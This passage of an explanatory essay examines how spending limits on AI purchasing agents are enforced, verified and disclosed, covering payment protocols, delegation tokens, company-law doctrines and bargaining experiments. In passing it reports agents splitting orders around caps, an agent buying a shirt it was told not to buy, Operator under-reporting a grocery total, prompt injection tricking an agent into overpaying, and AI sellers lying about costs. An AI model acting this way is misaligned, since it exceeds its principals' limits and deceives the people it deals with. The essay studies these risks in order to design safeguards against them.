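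Companies can enforce some of these limits by making the agent submit every offer through a form with fields for price, quantity, warranty length and days of credit. Ordinary code would check each field before the offer went out. It would reject a £40,000 annual commitment even though no payment was due.

Free text is harder to control because a fixed rule can't easily determine whether a sentence like "we'll look after you if anything breaks" offers a warranty. Sadon and colleagues recommend checking outgoing replies for confidential data, and a company could have a second model check them for commitments too. IMDA accepts that checks by a model can work best when a risk is hard to define in fixed rules. But the second model can be wrong, so it is safer to give the agent a list of approved terms and send any other request to a person.

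### Turning "£10,000 an order" into code

To enforce "£10,000 an order", a programmer has to settle questions that the finance manager may never have considered. Does it include tax? Does it include delivery? Suppose the boxes cost £9,600, delivery costs £150 and value added tax (VAT) is 20%. If G is the price of the goods, D is delivery and t is the tax rate, the supplier will charge

(G + D) × (1 + t) = (£9,600 + £150) × 1.2 = £11,700

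A company that reclaims its VAT may well regard this as a £9,750 order and approve it, but the payment card has to cover £11,700, including VAT. If the company sets a £10,000 limit in both its ordering tool and on the card, the tool will accept the order but the card payment will be declined, leaving the supplier with a confirmed order and no payment.

A spending limit should apply to the amount the merchant is about to charge, because the shelf price and the agent's own report can both be much lower. According to The Washington Post, the dozen eggs cost $13.19, but delivery ($7.99), service fees ($4), priority handling ($3), a tip ($3) and the bag (25 cents) brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported a total of $19.68. If Fowler had set a $20 limit, the purchase would have passed a check against either the shelf price or Operator's report.

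When someone gives an approximate limit, someone must also decide what range it allows. Li and colleagues surveyed 35 people about what "about N yuan" means when someone states a budget. The median answers allowed 17% below the stated amount and 13% above it. For their benchmark, they allowed 15% either way, or 5 yuan if that was more, and rounded the ends outward. In their example, "around 300 yuan" meant 250 to 350, whereas the median answer would have put the upper end at 339. The simplification is reasonable for a benchmark, but the same method would let an agent told "about £10,000" spend £11,500.

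An unclear limit can also weaken the company's case in court. If courts judge software's actual authority as they would a human agent's, a company that wrote "£10,000 an order" without mentioning VAT will struggle to show that a charge of £11,700 including VAT was unauthorised.

### Orders and budgets that agents split

If the company needs £18,000 of boxes and its agent may not place an order above £10,000, the agent can place two orders of £9,000 each. Both orders obey the instruction as written, though the finance manager would surely object. The agent may split the purchase only to get all the boxes within the maximum order size, without trying to evade the limit.

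A daily budget like the one in *APEX* would stop the second order if it came the same day, but not if it came the next morning. A weekly limit for each supplier would stop it the next morning too, but not if it went to a different supplier. A weekly limit across all suppliers would stop it in both cases, but might also block an urgent, unrelated purchase. The company has to choose which of these errors to accept.

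The service that approves the agent's requests has to count what the agent has ordered as well as what it has paid. If a supplier invoices after 30 days, a record of payments won't include the first order when the agent places its second. A similar problem can occur when two requests arrive at the same moment and the service approves both before recording either. The usual remedy is to set the money aside as soon as the service approves a request. Subscriptions need similar care, because one at £900 a month looks small but costs £10,800 over a year's contract.

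Several policies together can also allow an agent to spend more than the company intended. In *AESP* (2026), a design for agents' payments, a company can give one agent several spending policies, and the system approves a request if any one of them allows it. Suppose the packaging company normally sets a £10,000 limit and adds a £25,000 policy for emergencies. Unless the emergency policy has conditions that the software can check, the agent has a £25,000 limit for everything. AESP requires a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions, but this helps only if that person realises how the policies combine.

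The same money can also end up in several budgets when one agent gives work to others. An agent with £10,000 might create three helpers and tell each that it may spend £10,000, so the four budgets total £40,000. *Concordat* prevents this by subtracting each helper's budget from the first agent's. If one helper gets £4,000, the first agent has £6,000 left.

An early version of Concordat accepted negative amounts, so an agent with £10,000 could give a helper minus £5,000 and end up with £15,000. It also let agents keep running after they had used up a dollar budget. The next version fixed both faults, but they show that ordinary software bugs can make an enforced cap fail even if the model does nothing wrong.

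IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before launch to check that the restrictions work. The packaging company could start with a £9,600 order plus delivery and VAT, then try two £9,000 orders on the same day and two more on consecutive days. It should also ask the agent to promise a supplier £40,000 of business over a year. The finance manager should write down beforehand which of these attempts ought to fail, because the programmer may have understood the limit differently.

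## Letting a counterparty check a limit without publishing it

The supplier can't see the company's cap, however well the company tests it. If the supplier doubts an £18,000 order, it can ask the company, but the company won't want to reveal that its agent may spend up to £10,000. The company could instead run a system that takes the order from the supplier, compares it with the agent's limit and returns only yes or no.

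This lets the company confirm an order almost as safely as it could show a lender a board resolution. A plain yes reveals only that the cap is at least as large as the order.

A yes-or-no service can still reveal the cap if the supplier may ask about any amount. Suppose the supplier guesses that the cap is a multiple of £100 up to £20,000, which leaves 200 possibilities. Each answer can rule out about half of those remaining, so eight questions are enough to find the cap (2⁸ = 256). The company can prevent this by answering only about orders its agent has placed, once for each order, and by giving no reason when it refuses.

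### A signed permission in place of appearances

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general system of this kind. Anyone dealing with an AI agent could verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted what it is doing. The design extends OpenID Connect, the technology that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another, such as Google. The user signs in, registers the agent and signs a "delegation token". This token refers to two others, one identifying the user and one describing the agent, and it can include limits and an expiry time. A website checks the tokens before it deals with the agent.

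South and colleagues argue that their system would reduce the need for apparent authority, because the website could confirm the agent's authority instead of inferring it. This is convincing for an ordinary order. An agent can't create authority by claiming to have it, so the supplier needs something from the company itself, such as a token signed by the company. If the token covers the order, the supplier has good evidence of actual authority and doesn't need to argue about logins or past dealings.

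But somebody has to sign the token for the company. If a warehouse manager who may spend £5,000 signs a token for £20,000, the signature is genuine, but the supplier still has to ask whether the company allowed that manager to sign it. Apparent authority therefore still matters, but for the manager instead of the agent. This is an improvement, because courts have far more experience with managers than with purchasing software.

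The proposal also discloses the agent's limits by default. South and colleagues want the token to communicate them to the website, so that a booking service, for example, could enforce a spending limit itself. They mention an alternative in which the agent carries signed credentials and reveals only the details each transaction requires.

### How AP2 divides the check

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that any merchant or agent provider can use, applies that alternative to shopping. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for secure sign-in.

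AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases that an agent makes while its user is away. The user signs two open mandates beforehand, which set conditions without naming a final purchase. The open checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom. The open payment mandate covers how much it may pay and by what method. The purchase then goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts both open mandates. A screen that runs ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows them to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or something similar. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another program can't use them.
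2. The agent chooses a product, and the merchant signs a checkout, which records the items and the price.
3. The agent signs two closed mandates for that particular checkout. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its contents that no longer matches if anyone alters them.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet. If they pass, the credential provider issues a payment token.
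5. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the merchant, which makes its own checks and starts the payment.

| Who checks | Which mandates | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout | Permitted items, quantities and merchants |
| Credential provider and, where relevant, the card network | Payment | Amount, budget, payee and payment method |
| Merchant's payment processor | Payment, inside the token | That the payment belongs to this checkout |

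All these checks must run in ordinary code, even if the merchant uses a language model to talk to customers. If a verifier encounters a condition it doesn't recognise or can't evaluate, it must treat the check as failed, but it can then ask the user to approve the purchase directly.

When the credential provider refuses a payment, it sends the refusal to the agent. The merchant may notice only that a buyer did not complete an order. The merchant could keep cutting its price until the agent buys, but a shop can do that with human customers too.

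### The $199 shoes

AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a worked example with a $200 cap. The mandate gives amounts in cents, so the cap appears as 20000 and the payment as 19900. The credential provider checks that

0 ≤ 19,900 ≤ 20,000

and the $199 payment passes. The open mandate also records when it was created and when it expires, in seconds. The difference is 1,777,345,957 − 1,777,342,357 = 3,600 seconds, so the agent has one hour. In the example it signs the closed payment mandate after 13 seconds. AP2 recommends giving a mandate the shortest life that still lets the agent finish its task.

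AP2's *Checkout Mandate* gives the merchant's half of the example. The user has approved one pair of limited-edition gold trainers from a shop called Demo Merchant. The shop's software confirms that the mandate names this shop, that the trainers are on the list of acceptable items and that the order is for one pair. A price of $201 would pass the shop's check, because the checkout mandate contains no price limit, but the credential provider would refuse to issue a token.

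This arrangement works well for card payments but much less well for a supplier that ships first and invoices later, because the credential provider checks the amount only when the agent asks for a means of payment. The packaging supplier could check its mandate properly, ship £18,000 of boxes and discover the cap only when the invoice falls due. A mandate for a fixed number of boxes would let the supplier catch an order for too many. AP2 also lets its users define new conditions, which could include a price limit, but the supplier would have to see the limit to check it. For sales on credit, the company would do better to run its own yes-or-no service.

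### What selective disclosure hides

AP2 can also hide parts of a mandate from the party checking it. Suppose a user approves five shoe shops. Before anyone signs the mandate, the software replaces each shop's entry with a hash computed from the entry and a random value, called a salt. The signature covers the five hashes. When the agent buys from one of the shops, it reveals that shop's entry and salt. The shop's software recomputes the hash and finds it in the signed list. The shop also sees the other four hashes but can't work out which shops they stand for.

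Without the salt, the shop could compute the hash of each rival's entry and look for a match, because there aren't many shoe shops. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the software may also add decoy hashes so that the shop can't tell how many rivals the user approved.

Version 0.2 uses this technique for list entries, such as shops, products and payment cards, but not for the amount. The $200 cap appears as an ordinary number in the payment mandate, so anyone who checks the mandate can read it. Cryptographic proofs can show that a number is below a hidden maximum, but the protocol doesn't use them. It keeps the cap from the merchant by having someone else check it.

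That protection disappears if the merchant also fills a role that can see the cap. AP2 allows a merchant to act as its own payment processor, and the processor has to verify the user's signature on the payment mandate. A large retailer that processes its own payments can therefore see the $200 cap. It can also see the cap if it acts as the credential provider, perhaps because the user has saved a card with it. The retailer has already signed a checkout at $199, so it can't raise the price of those shoes, but it could store the cap and use it the next time the agent shops there.

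### What merchants saw in version 0.1

Version 0.1 of AP2 gave merchants much more information. When the user would be away, they signed an "intent mandate" describing what they wanted in ordinary language, and the agent shared it with the merchant. In one example, a user wants two tickets to a concert in Las Vegas, as close to the stage as possible, for up to $1,000. The merchant finds three sets of seats that fit. It can sell the cheapest set or ask the user to choose, but a merchant that knows the budget will be tempted to sell the seats priced closest to $1,000.

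Another example in version 0.1 shows the temptation clearly. A user wants a green jacket that is out of stock and will pay up to 20% more for it. The merchant's agent reads this in the mandate and quotes a higher price. The document presents this as a benefit, and it may be one if the shop has to order the jacket specially, but a shop that already has one in stock could also charge the extra 20%.

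Showing the merchant the budget does simplify disputes. A merchant that had received the $1,000 limit and charged $1,100 could hardly claim it didn't know. Version 0.1 suggests comparing the intent mandate with the order in this situation. Under version 0.2, a merchant that sees no price limit can't spot the breach, so it has to be able to rely on the credential provider's answer.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, is closer to version 0.2. It creates a signed record of what the user authorised and uses selective disclosure to show each party only the part it needs.

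### Why a budget needs a running total

To check a cap on a single purchase, the verifier needs only the price and the cap. Checking a total budget also requires a running tally of what the agent has already spent, like the one a spending service keeps. If an agent with a $1,000 budget has already spent $400 and $350, a $300 purchase fails because it would bring the total to $1,050.

A merchant can't make this check alone, because it doesn't know what the agent has bought elsewhere. The bookseller in *Mussey v Beecher* had the same problem when an agent falsely told him there was still room under a $2,000 limit. A credential provider that kept a running total of the agent's purchases could have told the bookseller that the claim was false without revealing what else the agent had bought.

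The total is reliable only if every payment goes through the same counter. If the mandate allows cards from two different wallets and each wallet keeps its own total, the agent could spend $1,000 through each. The user can avoid this by allowing only one card. The published rule also adds each approved payment to the total but has no step for subtracting refunds, so $350 of returned goods might still count against the budget.

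Even the $200 mandate for one pair of shoes requires a record of whether it has been used, or the agent could use it twice and spend $398. AP2 forbids an agent to use a mandate again until it receives a receipt rejecting the first attempt. Credential providers may refuse overlapping purchases, but the protocol doesn't require them to. It should, because the main safeguard against double spending currently depends on the agent, and AP2's own security rules treat every language model as a potential attacker.

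### What a valid mandate does not prove

A mandate can pass every check and still not match what the user wanted. The agent drafts it, and AP2 doesn't cover how the agent decides what to put in it. If a shopper asks for a camera for at most $300 and the agent drafts a mandate for $3,000, the shopper can catch the error on the approval screen, but if they approve the mandate without reading it, it is valid.

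AP2 allows a trusted agent provider to show the mandate to the user and then sign it with the provider's own key, instead of having the user sign. The merchant then has the provider's assurance that the user consented, which is weaker evidence than the user's own signature, particularly when the user's complaint is about the provider.

A valid mandate also doesn't prove the purchase was a good one. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it is designed to limit the damage. A seller who tricks an agent into paying $199 for a $120 pair of shoes stays below the $200 cap, so every check passes.

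Mistakes can also come from the software that reads the mandate. AP2 defines the maximum for a payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its short examples sets the maximum at 100.50. Its example of a budget is 1000.00, with no indication of whether that means dollars or cents. One program could read the budget as $1,000 and another as $10, and the signature would be valid either way.

### The shirt that the agent was told not to buy

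Some limits never reach anyone who could check them. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the customer's account, the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

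The problem is the agent's standing permission to use the customer's account. The customer may have granted it weeks earlier, and it still works at the checkout. The retailer receives a valid access token and sells the shirt without seeing today's instruction not to buy, which stays inside the agent provider's system.

Luitel proposes that the provider turn the request into limits that other companies can enforce, such as 15 minutes of searching, no purchase, and no passing buying power to another agent. The user would approve these limits before the agent started. The provider would then sign a record linking the account, the agent and the task, so that the retailer and the payment service could check it.

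That would help a great deal, provided the user sees the limits first. A signature shows who issued a record and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the record was accurate when it was issued. The provider that writes this record is also the company the customer will blame.

AP2 would handle the shirt purchase differently. A user who wants the agent only to search has no reason to sign a purchase mandate, so a retailer that requires one would refuse the order. But if the retailer also lets agents buy through a saved login, the agent can buy the shirt that way. A ban on buying works only if the retailer treats a missing permission as a prohibition.

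As with the $900 camera, the retailer has a good claim to be paid, and the customer may have to return the shirt and claim any cost from the provider.

### What the AI AGENT Act would require

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would create some of the missing standards. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would make large online platforms give a user's authorised agent access on the same terms as the user. Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. Agents would have to follow their users' instructions and expectations, avoid self-dealing and keep real-time records that others can audit. Providers couldn't remove these duties through their terms of service.

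The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or write standards for proving that a user has delegated authority to an agent and for withdrawing that authority.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, an earlier discussion draft from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026), is more detailed but covers only platforms with more than 50 million US customers, so it would not reach the packaging supplier or a small shop. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission. The user could ask to see the agent's records, except any they had told it to delete, but the draft gives merchants no such right. A merchant in a dispute might therefore depend on records that the customer controls and may already have erased.

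The agent that bought the shirt would break its duty to follow the user's directions, and the FTC could act against a provider whose agents did this repeatedly. But the bill doesn't specify who pays for the shirt. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill leaves open when an agent legally binds its user and how to divide the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authority. Luitel adds that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence connecting the provider, the retailer and the payment service.

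The bill is also at an early stage. According to the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day Warner introduced it. It was still pending there when Davis Wright Tremaine reviewed it.

### Should a passed check bind the deployer?

Until a legislature settles the matter, courts will have to decide what legal effect a yes has. Suppose the finance manager mistakenly sets the agent's limit at £100,000 instead of £10,000. The supplier asks about the £18,000 order, and the company's system answers yes. The company should have to pay, because it chose the system that would announce its decisions to suppliers, much like the employer in *Kelly v Fraser*. If the company could later disown the answer, careful suppliers would still have to phone, which would defeat the purpose of the check.

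US law already protects a bank that follows a reasonable security procedure agreed with a business customer. A supplier that uses the company's own procedure to check an agent's limit deserves similar protection.

The system's answer should be conclusive only on the point the system checked. Confirmation that the agent may spend £9,600 doesn't approve a clause in the same order committing the company to buy all its packaging from this supplier for five years. Nor does it protect a supplier that knows the order is a mistake. But a supplier that was only uneasy about the amount should be able to ship once the system confirms it.

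When several parties share the checking, as in AP2, each should be responsible for its own checks. A merchant that wrongly approves an item missing from the user's list shouldn't be able to rely on that approval. If the credential provider wrongly approves a $250 purchase under a $200 cap that the merchant couldn't see, the merchant isn't at fault, so the user should have to honour the purchase and seek to recover the loss from the credential provider.

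Stolen keys are the hardest case. If a thief copies the key from the company's own server and signs a mandate for £18,000, the company should bear the loss because it was in the best position to protect the key. If the thief got the key by breaking into the supplier's systems, the supplier should bear the loss. The company should have to prove where the theft happened, because otherwise it could disown any unwelcome order by claiming that its key was stolen.

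Consumers should have more room than companies to challenge a mandate. A company can test its own system and employ someone to set the limits, while a shopper approves whatever the provider's app shows. A valid mandate should therefore be strong but not conclusive evidence that a consumer consented. UK payment law treats the record of a card payment similarly. AP2 doesn't settle the question. Version 0.2 leaves dispute handling to others, and version 0.1 describes its table of likely disputes as a non-binding guide.

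### Should a merchant that skips the check lose protection?

A company has little reason to offer a check that binds it to every yes unless it gets something in return. The natural exchange is that the company should not be bound when the supplier could easily have asked but didn't, and the answer would have been no.

American law already has a version of this rule for parties that agree on a procedure. South and colleagues point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a party that skips an agreed procedure for detecting errors can lose the benefit of an error the procedure would have caught. They see authenticated delegation as the digital equivalent of such a procedure. However, an order above a private cap may not count as an "error" under the Act, because the supplier received exactly the order the agent sent. A company and supplier that want this result should write it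 into their contract.

Whatever the contract provides, it is worth keeping the requirement that a skipped check counts against the supplier only if it would have caught the problem. Suppose the supplier ships the £18,000 order without asking. If the agent's limit was £20,000, the check would have made no difference, so the company can't use the omission to escape the order. If the limit was £10,000, the check would have stopped the order, and the supplier should lose.

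Without an agreement, the earlier comparison of costs supports penalising a supplier only for skipping a cheap check that it knew about. A company hasn't really offered a checking service if it mentions the service only once, on page 40 of its purchasing terms. If the service is down when the order arrives, the ordinary rules on reliance should apply.

The company must also fix the limit before the agent orders. Otherwise it could wait for packaging prices to fall, lower the limit and then answer no. A signed mandate makes this difficult because it records the limit at signing. A company that runs its own yes-or-no service should keep a dated record of every change to the limit. If it can't produce that record, a court should be reluctant to accept that the answer would have been no.

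A merchant that accepts a mandate without verifying it has a much weaker excuse than one that has never adopted mandates. AP2 lets merchants hand verification to their payment processor, so even a small shop may not need to build the check itself. A merchant that doesn't support mandates can send an AP2 error message, after which the agent may fall back on an ordinary checkout. That merchant hasn't skipped any check, and a deployer that wants every order checked can tell its payment system to refuse the purchase.

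## Choosing which limits to make public

A company could publish its agent's limits instead of running a checking service. If its website gave the cap as £10,000 an order, the packaging supplier could hardly complain that the company had hidden it. The company would probably also want the law to treat every supplier as knowing the figure, whether or not they had looked. Company law did much the same for over a century through constructive notice, which many legislatures eventually decided was unfair.

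### Why deemed knowledge fell out of favour

Courts developed constructive notice when there were few companies. Seely reports that the legal scholar J. S. McLennan thought it had become absurd to expect everyone who deals with a company to read its registered documents. In *Re Jon Beauforte* (1953), a company whose registered objects were making clothes switched to making veneered panels, and ordered coke for its factory on notepaper that mentioned the panels. When the company went into liquidation, the coke supplier could not claim the price, because the law treated the supplier as knowing from the register that the company had no power to make panels.

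The courts had meant the doctrine to protect a company's shareholders and creditors, but Seely cites Jennifer Payne's view that it did little for either. The unpaid coke supplier was itself a creditor.

The UK limited the doctrine when it joined the European Communities. Section 9(1) of the European Communities Act 1972 protected people who dealt with a company in good faith from limits in its constitution, much as its successor, section 40 of the Companies Act 2006, does now. In *TCB Ltd v Gray* (1986), a company's articles required a director to sign a debenture, but someone else signed it under a power of attorney from the director. The debenture would have been invalid at common law, but the lender could enforce it under section 9(1). Parliament widened the protection in 1989.

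South Africa's Companies Act 2008 abolished most of the doctrine too, so the law no longer presumes that outsiders know what a filed document says. The main exception is for companies with special restrictions in their founding document. Such a company must add "RF", for "ring-fenced", to its name and point out the restrictions in its notice of incorporation. The law then presumes that outsiders know them. This is fairer than the old doctrine because the warning appears wherever the company's name does, though a supplier still has to look up what the restriction is.

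An outsider whom the law treats as knowing about a limit can also lose its claim against the agent. Seely relays E. Olivier's argument that such an outsider cannot easily claim that the agent misled it about the limit. Software has no money to pay such a claim, but a firm like the imaginary literary agency LitAI does. If the law treated publishers as having read an author's published limits, LitAI might escape liability for exceeding them.

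Legislatures can also protect outsiders too much. An earlier South African law upheld some contracts beyond a company's powers even if the outsider and the director both knew the company lacked those powers. S. J. Naudé criticised this because it let them collude at the company's expense. A published limit should therefore count against a supplier if it has read the limit, but not if it merely could have.

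### Limits that have no effect even when published

EU company law is stricter with companies. Under article 9(2) of *Directive (EU) 2017/1132 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), a company cannot use limits on the powers of its organs, such as its board, against third parties "even if they have been disclosed". Suppose a company's statutes, its founding rules, forbid the managing director to sign contracts above €50,000, and the company files them on the public register. If the director signs a contract for €80,000, the company generally has to honour it.

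The directive allows a few exceptions. An organ still cannot exercise powers that the law itself denies it. Member states may also release a company from an act outside its stated objects if the company proves that the third party knew the act was outside them or could not have been unaware of it. Filing the statutes is not enough to prove this.

Under article 9(3), national law may let a company rely on a published rule that one named person, or several people together, must represent it. The rule has to concern the general power of representation, so a requirement that two directors always sign together can qualify, but a second signature needed only above €50,000 probably can't. Under article 8, once a company has published its representatives' names, it cannot use a fault in their appointment to escape a contract unless the third party knew of the fault. Outsiders can therefore rely on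 the register to find out who represents the company, and rarely need to search it for spending limits.

An AI purchasing agent isn't a company organ, so article 9 doesn't govern the packaging dispute. The case for ignoring published limits is also weaker for agents than for boards. A supplier that reads about an agent's limit can ask a person at the company to approve the order, but an outsider dealing with a board usually has nobody more senior to ask.

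### The German Prokura

German law takes another approach, in which a business publishes that someone has authority and a statute, section 49 of the Commercial Code, fixes how far it extends. The business grants an employee a Prokura, a broad power to act for it, and enters the grant in the commercial register. *Authorizations in Germany*, a guide from the Hamburg Chamber of Commerce (IHK), explains that a Prokura covers every kind of transaction involved in running a commercial business. The holder needs express authority to sell or mortgage land, and cannot make fundamental decisions such as winding up the company.

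Koerber and Effer-Uhe (2009) explain in *Anforderungen an den Nachweis der Vertretungsmacht* that the transaction need only be something that some commercial business would do, even if it doesn't suit the particular business. A bakery's Prokura holder could therefore bind the bakery to a purchase of lorry parts. Swiss law is narrower, since under article 459 of droit-bilingue.ch's *The Code of Obligations* (1911), the equivalent power covers transactions within the scope of the owner's own business.

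Section 50 of the German code makes private restrictions on a Prokura ineffective against outsiders. In the IHK's example, a merchant and an employee agree that the employee may only buy goods, but the employee sells some of the merchant's goods. The sale binds the merchant, who may have a claim against the employee. Austria's parallel provision, *§ 50 UGB Unbeschränkbarkeit der Prokura* (published on JUSLINE), specifically rules out restricting a Prokura to certain kinds of transaction, circumstances, periods or places.

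Outsiders can still lose this protection in two cases, according to Universität Siegen's *Die Prokura*: they collude with the holder against the business, or the holder deliberately abuses the power and they either know this or fail to notice it despite special circumstances. Austria's Supreme Court (OGH, 1979) held that outsiders generally need not investigate private restrictions. Carelessness can count against them only if they could have recognised that the holder was deliberately harming the business. This approach is much more favourable to outsiders than the Privy Council's reasonable-inquiry test.

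A business that finds the full power too dangerous can grant a joint Prokura, whose holder can act only together with someone else. The IHK's example is an inexperienced employee who must sign with a more experienced one. An outsider can learn that a second person must agree without learning anything about the company's budget.

Holders usually sign "ppa.", short for *per procura*. The similar English "per pro" on a bill of exchange has almost the opposite effect, because it gives notice that the signer's authority is limited. Both abbreviations work because a statute gives each a fixed meaning.

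German law also has narrower standard powers. Ordinary commercial authority covers the transactions that normally go with a business or a particular job. Under section 54 of the *German Commercial Code* (Trans-Lex), it excludes taking out loans, conducting litigation and selling land unless the business specifically grants those powers. Other restrictions affect only outsiders who knew or should have known of them. According to the IHK guide, travelling sales staff can make contracts but cannot change existing ones, particularly their payment deadlines, and shop staff can make the shop's usual sales but cannot buy goods for it.

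### Individual notices or standard classes

These rules suggest two ways to publish an AI agent's authority. Each deployer could publish its own limits, or a legislature, trade body or marketplace could define a few classes of agent for deployers to choose from.

A company that writes its own notice can describe exactly what it wants. But a supplier with 5,000 customers may receive 5,000 different notices, which may disagree on whether VAT counts towards the cap. Software can read the numbers quickly, but it cannot reliably settle what an ambiguous notice means.

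Standard classes of agent would be easier for suppliers. An "ordering agent", for example, could buy goods and pay for them immediately, but could not accept credit or make commitments lasting more than a month. A "contracting agent" could also negotiate credit terms and contracts of up to a year. A company could still set a £10,000 cap on either, but the cap would not bind suppliers, just as a private restriction on a Prokura does not. If the company failed to enforce the cap, it would have to honour an otherwise ordinary £18,000 order.

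A standard class also reveals very little about the company that chooses it. If 10,000 deployers use the same class, a seller can't tell from it how much any one of them has to spend. But no class will suit every business. The full Prokura would be far too broad for software that sometimes orders the wrong quantity, and German law allows only natural persons to hold one. Classes for AI agents should therefore be narrow, and a person should confirm anything outside them.

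Marketplaces could define classes of agent in their own rules without waiting for legislation. Under UNCITRAL's Model Law, those rules can already decide how to attribute an automated order. A supplier agrees to the rules when it joins the marketplace, which is a much better reason for binding the supplier than a notice on a customer's website.

### What sellers do with a known budget

The main risk of publishing a spending limit is that sellers will charge up to it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested what happens when the other side knows an AI agent's limit.

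In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) simulated negotiations in which a person would accept no less than a certain amount. A careful rule-based agent captured 70% of the available gain above that minimum. Adding one sentence that disclosed the minimum cut this to zero. For someone who would sell a bicycle for as little as $400 and could get at most $500, that is the difference between receiving $470 and $400. Liu programmed the other side to offer exactly the disclosed minimum and hold to it, so the result is a worst case rather than a measure of how current AI counterparties behave.

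In the 2025 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some buyers paid more than the retail price, mostly when their budgets were 20% above it. In the conversations the researchers examined, this often happened after the seller asked early for the buyer's budget. The buyer revealed it, the seller moved its offer towards that figure, and the buyer accepted. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay in this way.

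Buyers with generous budgets also bargained less. The average discount differed by almost nine percentage points between the budget with the largest discounts and the one with the smallest. Part of that gap may exist because a low budget rules out expensive deals. Secrecy cannot fix the rest, because an agent told it can spend more may settle sooner even if the seller doesn't know its budget.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that AI sellers often failed to use what they knew. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained over cheap groceries. When the seller knew the most the buyer would pay, the buyer did better than when neither side knew the other's limit. On a scale where a bag of rice is worth $1 to the seller and $2 to the buyer, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average price was about $1.29 when the seller knew the buyer's limit and $1.47 when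 it didn't. GPT-5.5's averages were about $1.41 and $1.56. The informed sellers misled buyers about their own costs but conceded too much to the buyers' low opening offers.

Training can make sellers much tougher. The same researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more as a seller. One version knew the buyer's limit and sold at an average price slightly above it, about $2.03 in the rice example. But training raised prices by about as much when the seller did not know the limit, so keeping it secret would have done little to protect the buyer. An enforced cap would have blocked the sales above the limit. The trained seller also lost many deals, so companies may not want to train their sellers so aggressively.

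Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested newer models. In one game, a buyer and a seller bargained over a single item, knowing either each other's exact limits or only whether a profitable deal was possible. If v is the item's value to the buyer, c is its cost to the seller and p is the price, the researchers scored each deal as

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

An equal split of the gain scores 1 and no deal scores 0. If packaging costs the supplier £7,000 and the buyer would pay up to £10,000, a price of £8,500 scores 1 and a price of £9,700 scores 0.36. With exact limits, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.71 to 0.83, while Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17 and GPT-5.1's fell from 0.77 to 0.57.

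Disclosing exact limits can also prevent deals. In the same study, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price to an auction. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains from trade when they knew only how everyone's limits ranked, but 64.1% when they knew the exact limits. Sellers asked for more than buyers offered, so trades that would have benefited both sides failed. Because both sides' limits were public, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of publishing a buyer's cap.

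A company that publishes its cap can't predict how much it will lose by doing so, because that depends on the seller's model and training. The loss may grow as developers build better sellers. For example, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes training a seller to question three buyers with hidden budgets. The buyers all open at 25% to 30% of the list price, so the seller cannot tell from the first offers which one has the largest budget.

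Even if a company keeps its spending cap private, its agent's conversation with a seller can reveal roughly how much it would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 shopped for headphones, and another copy of the model estimated the shopper's maximum price from the conversation. When the shopping agent had a confidential budget, an extra $100 in the budget raised the estimate by only $21. When it instead had a description of the shopper, such as a graduate student or a serious audiophile, an extra $100 in the intended maximum raised the estimate by about $100. The study did not measure the prices paid, but a seller could clearly use such estimates. A company deciding whether to publish its cap should also consider what else it tells its agent about itself.

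In most of these experiments, the limit is the most a buyer would pay for one item. An order cap is often much looser. From a £10,000 cap, a seller can infer almost nothing about what the company would pay for £600 of tape, but a great deal if most of the company's orders come to £9,000. If publishing the cap added £50 to each of 100 such orders a year, the company would lose £5,000 a year, five times what the enforced cap cost it in the earlier example.

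### Fraud, stale notices and unread notices

A published threshold also helps thieves. Someone who steals the agent's login and knows that a person reviews orders above £10,000 will order £9,900 of goods. If the threshold were private, the thief would have to guess it, and guessing too high might alert the company. A dishonest supplier could likewise split an invoice to stay below a published threshold.

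Notices also go out of date. In another of the IHK's examples, a merchant dismisses a Prokura holder but forgets to remove the entry from the register. If the former employee then makes a contract with someone who doesn't know about the dismissal, that person can rely on the entry. The same rule should apply to AI agents. If a company publishes a £20,000 cap and later lowers it privately to £10,000, it should still have to honour an £18,000 order.

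Limits can change during a negotiation. In Liu's benchmark, the simulated principal tightened its limit on the third turn in 30% of situations. A supplier that read the limit at the start would have had the wrong figure by the end. The supplier's software should therefore read the notice when it accepts the order, and the company should have to honour whatever the notice stated at that moment.

Small businesses would suffer most if the law treated them as knowing every published limit. A shop that takes 20 orders a year from AI agents is no more likely to search for notices than the coke supplier was to read its customer's registered objects. A limit should bind the shop only if its checkout system received the notice with the order and could act on it, or if someone at the shop actually knew of the limit.

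### Five questions about a limit

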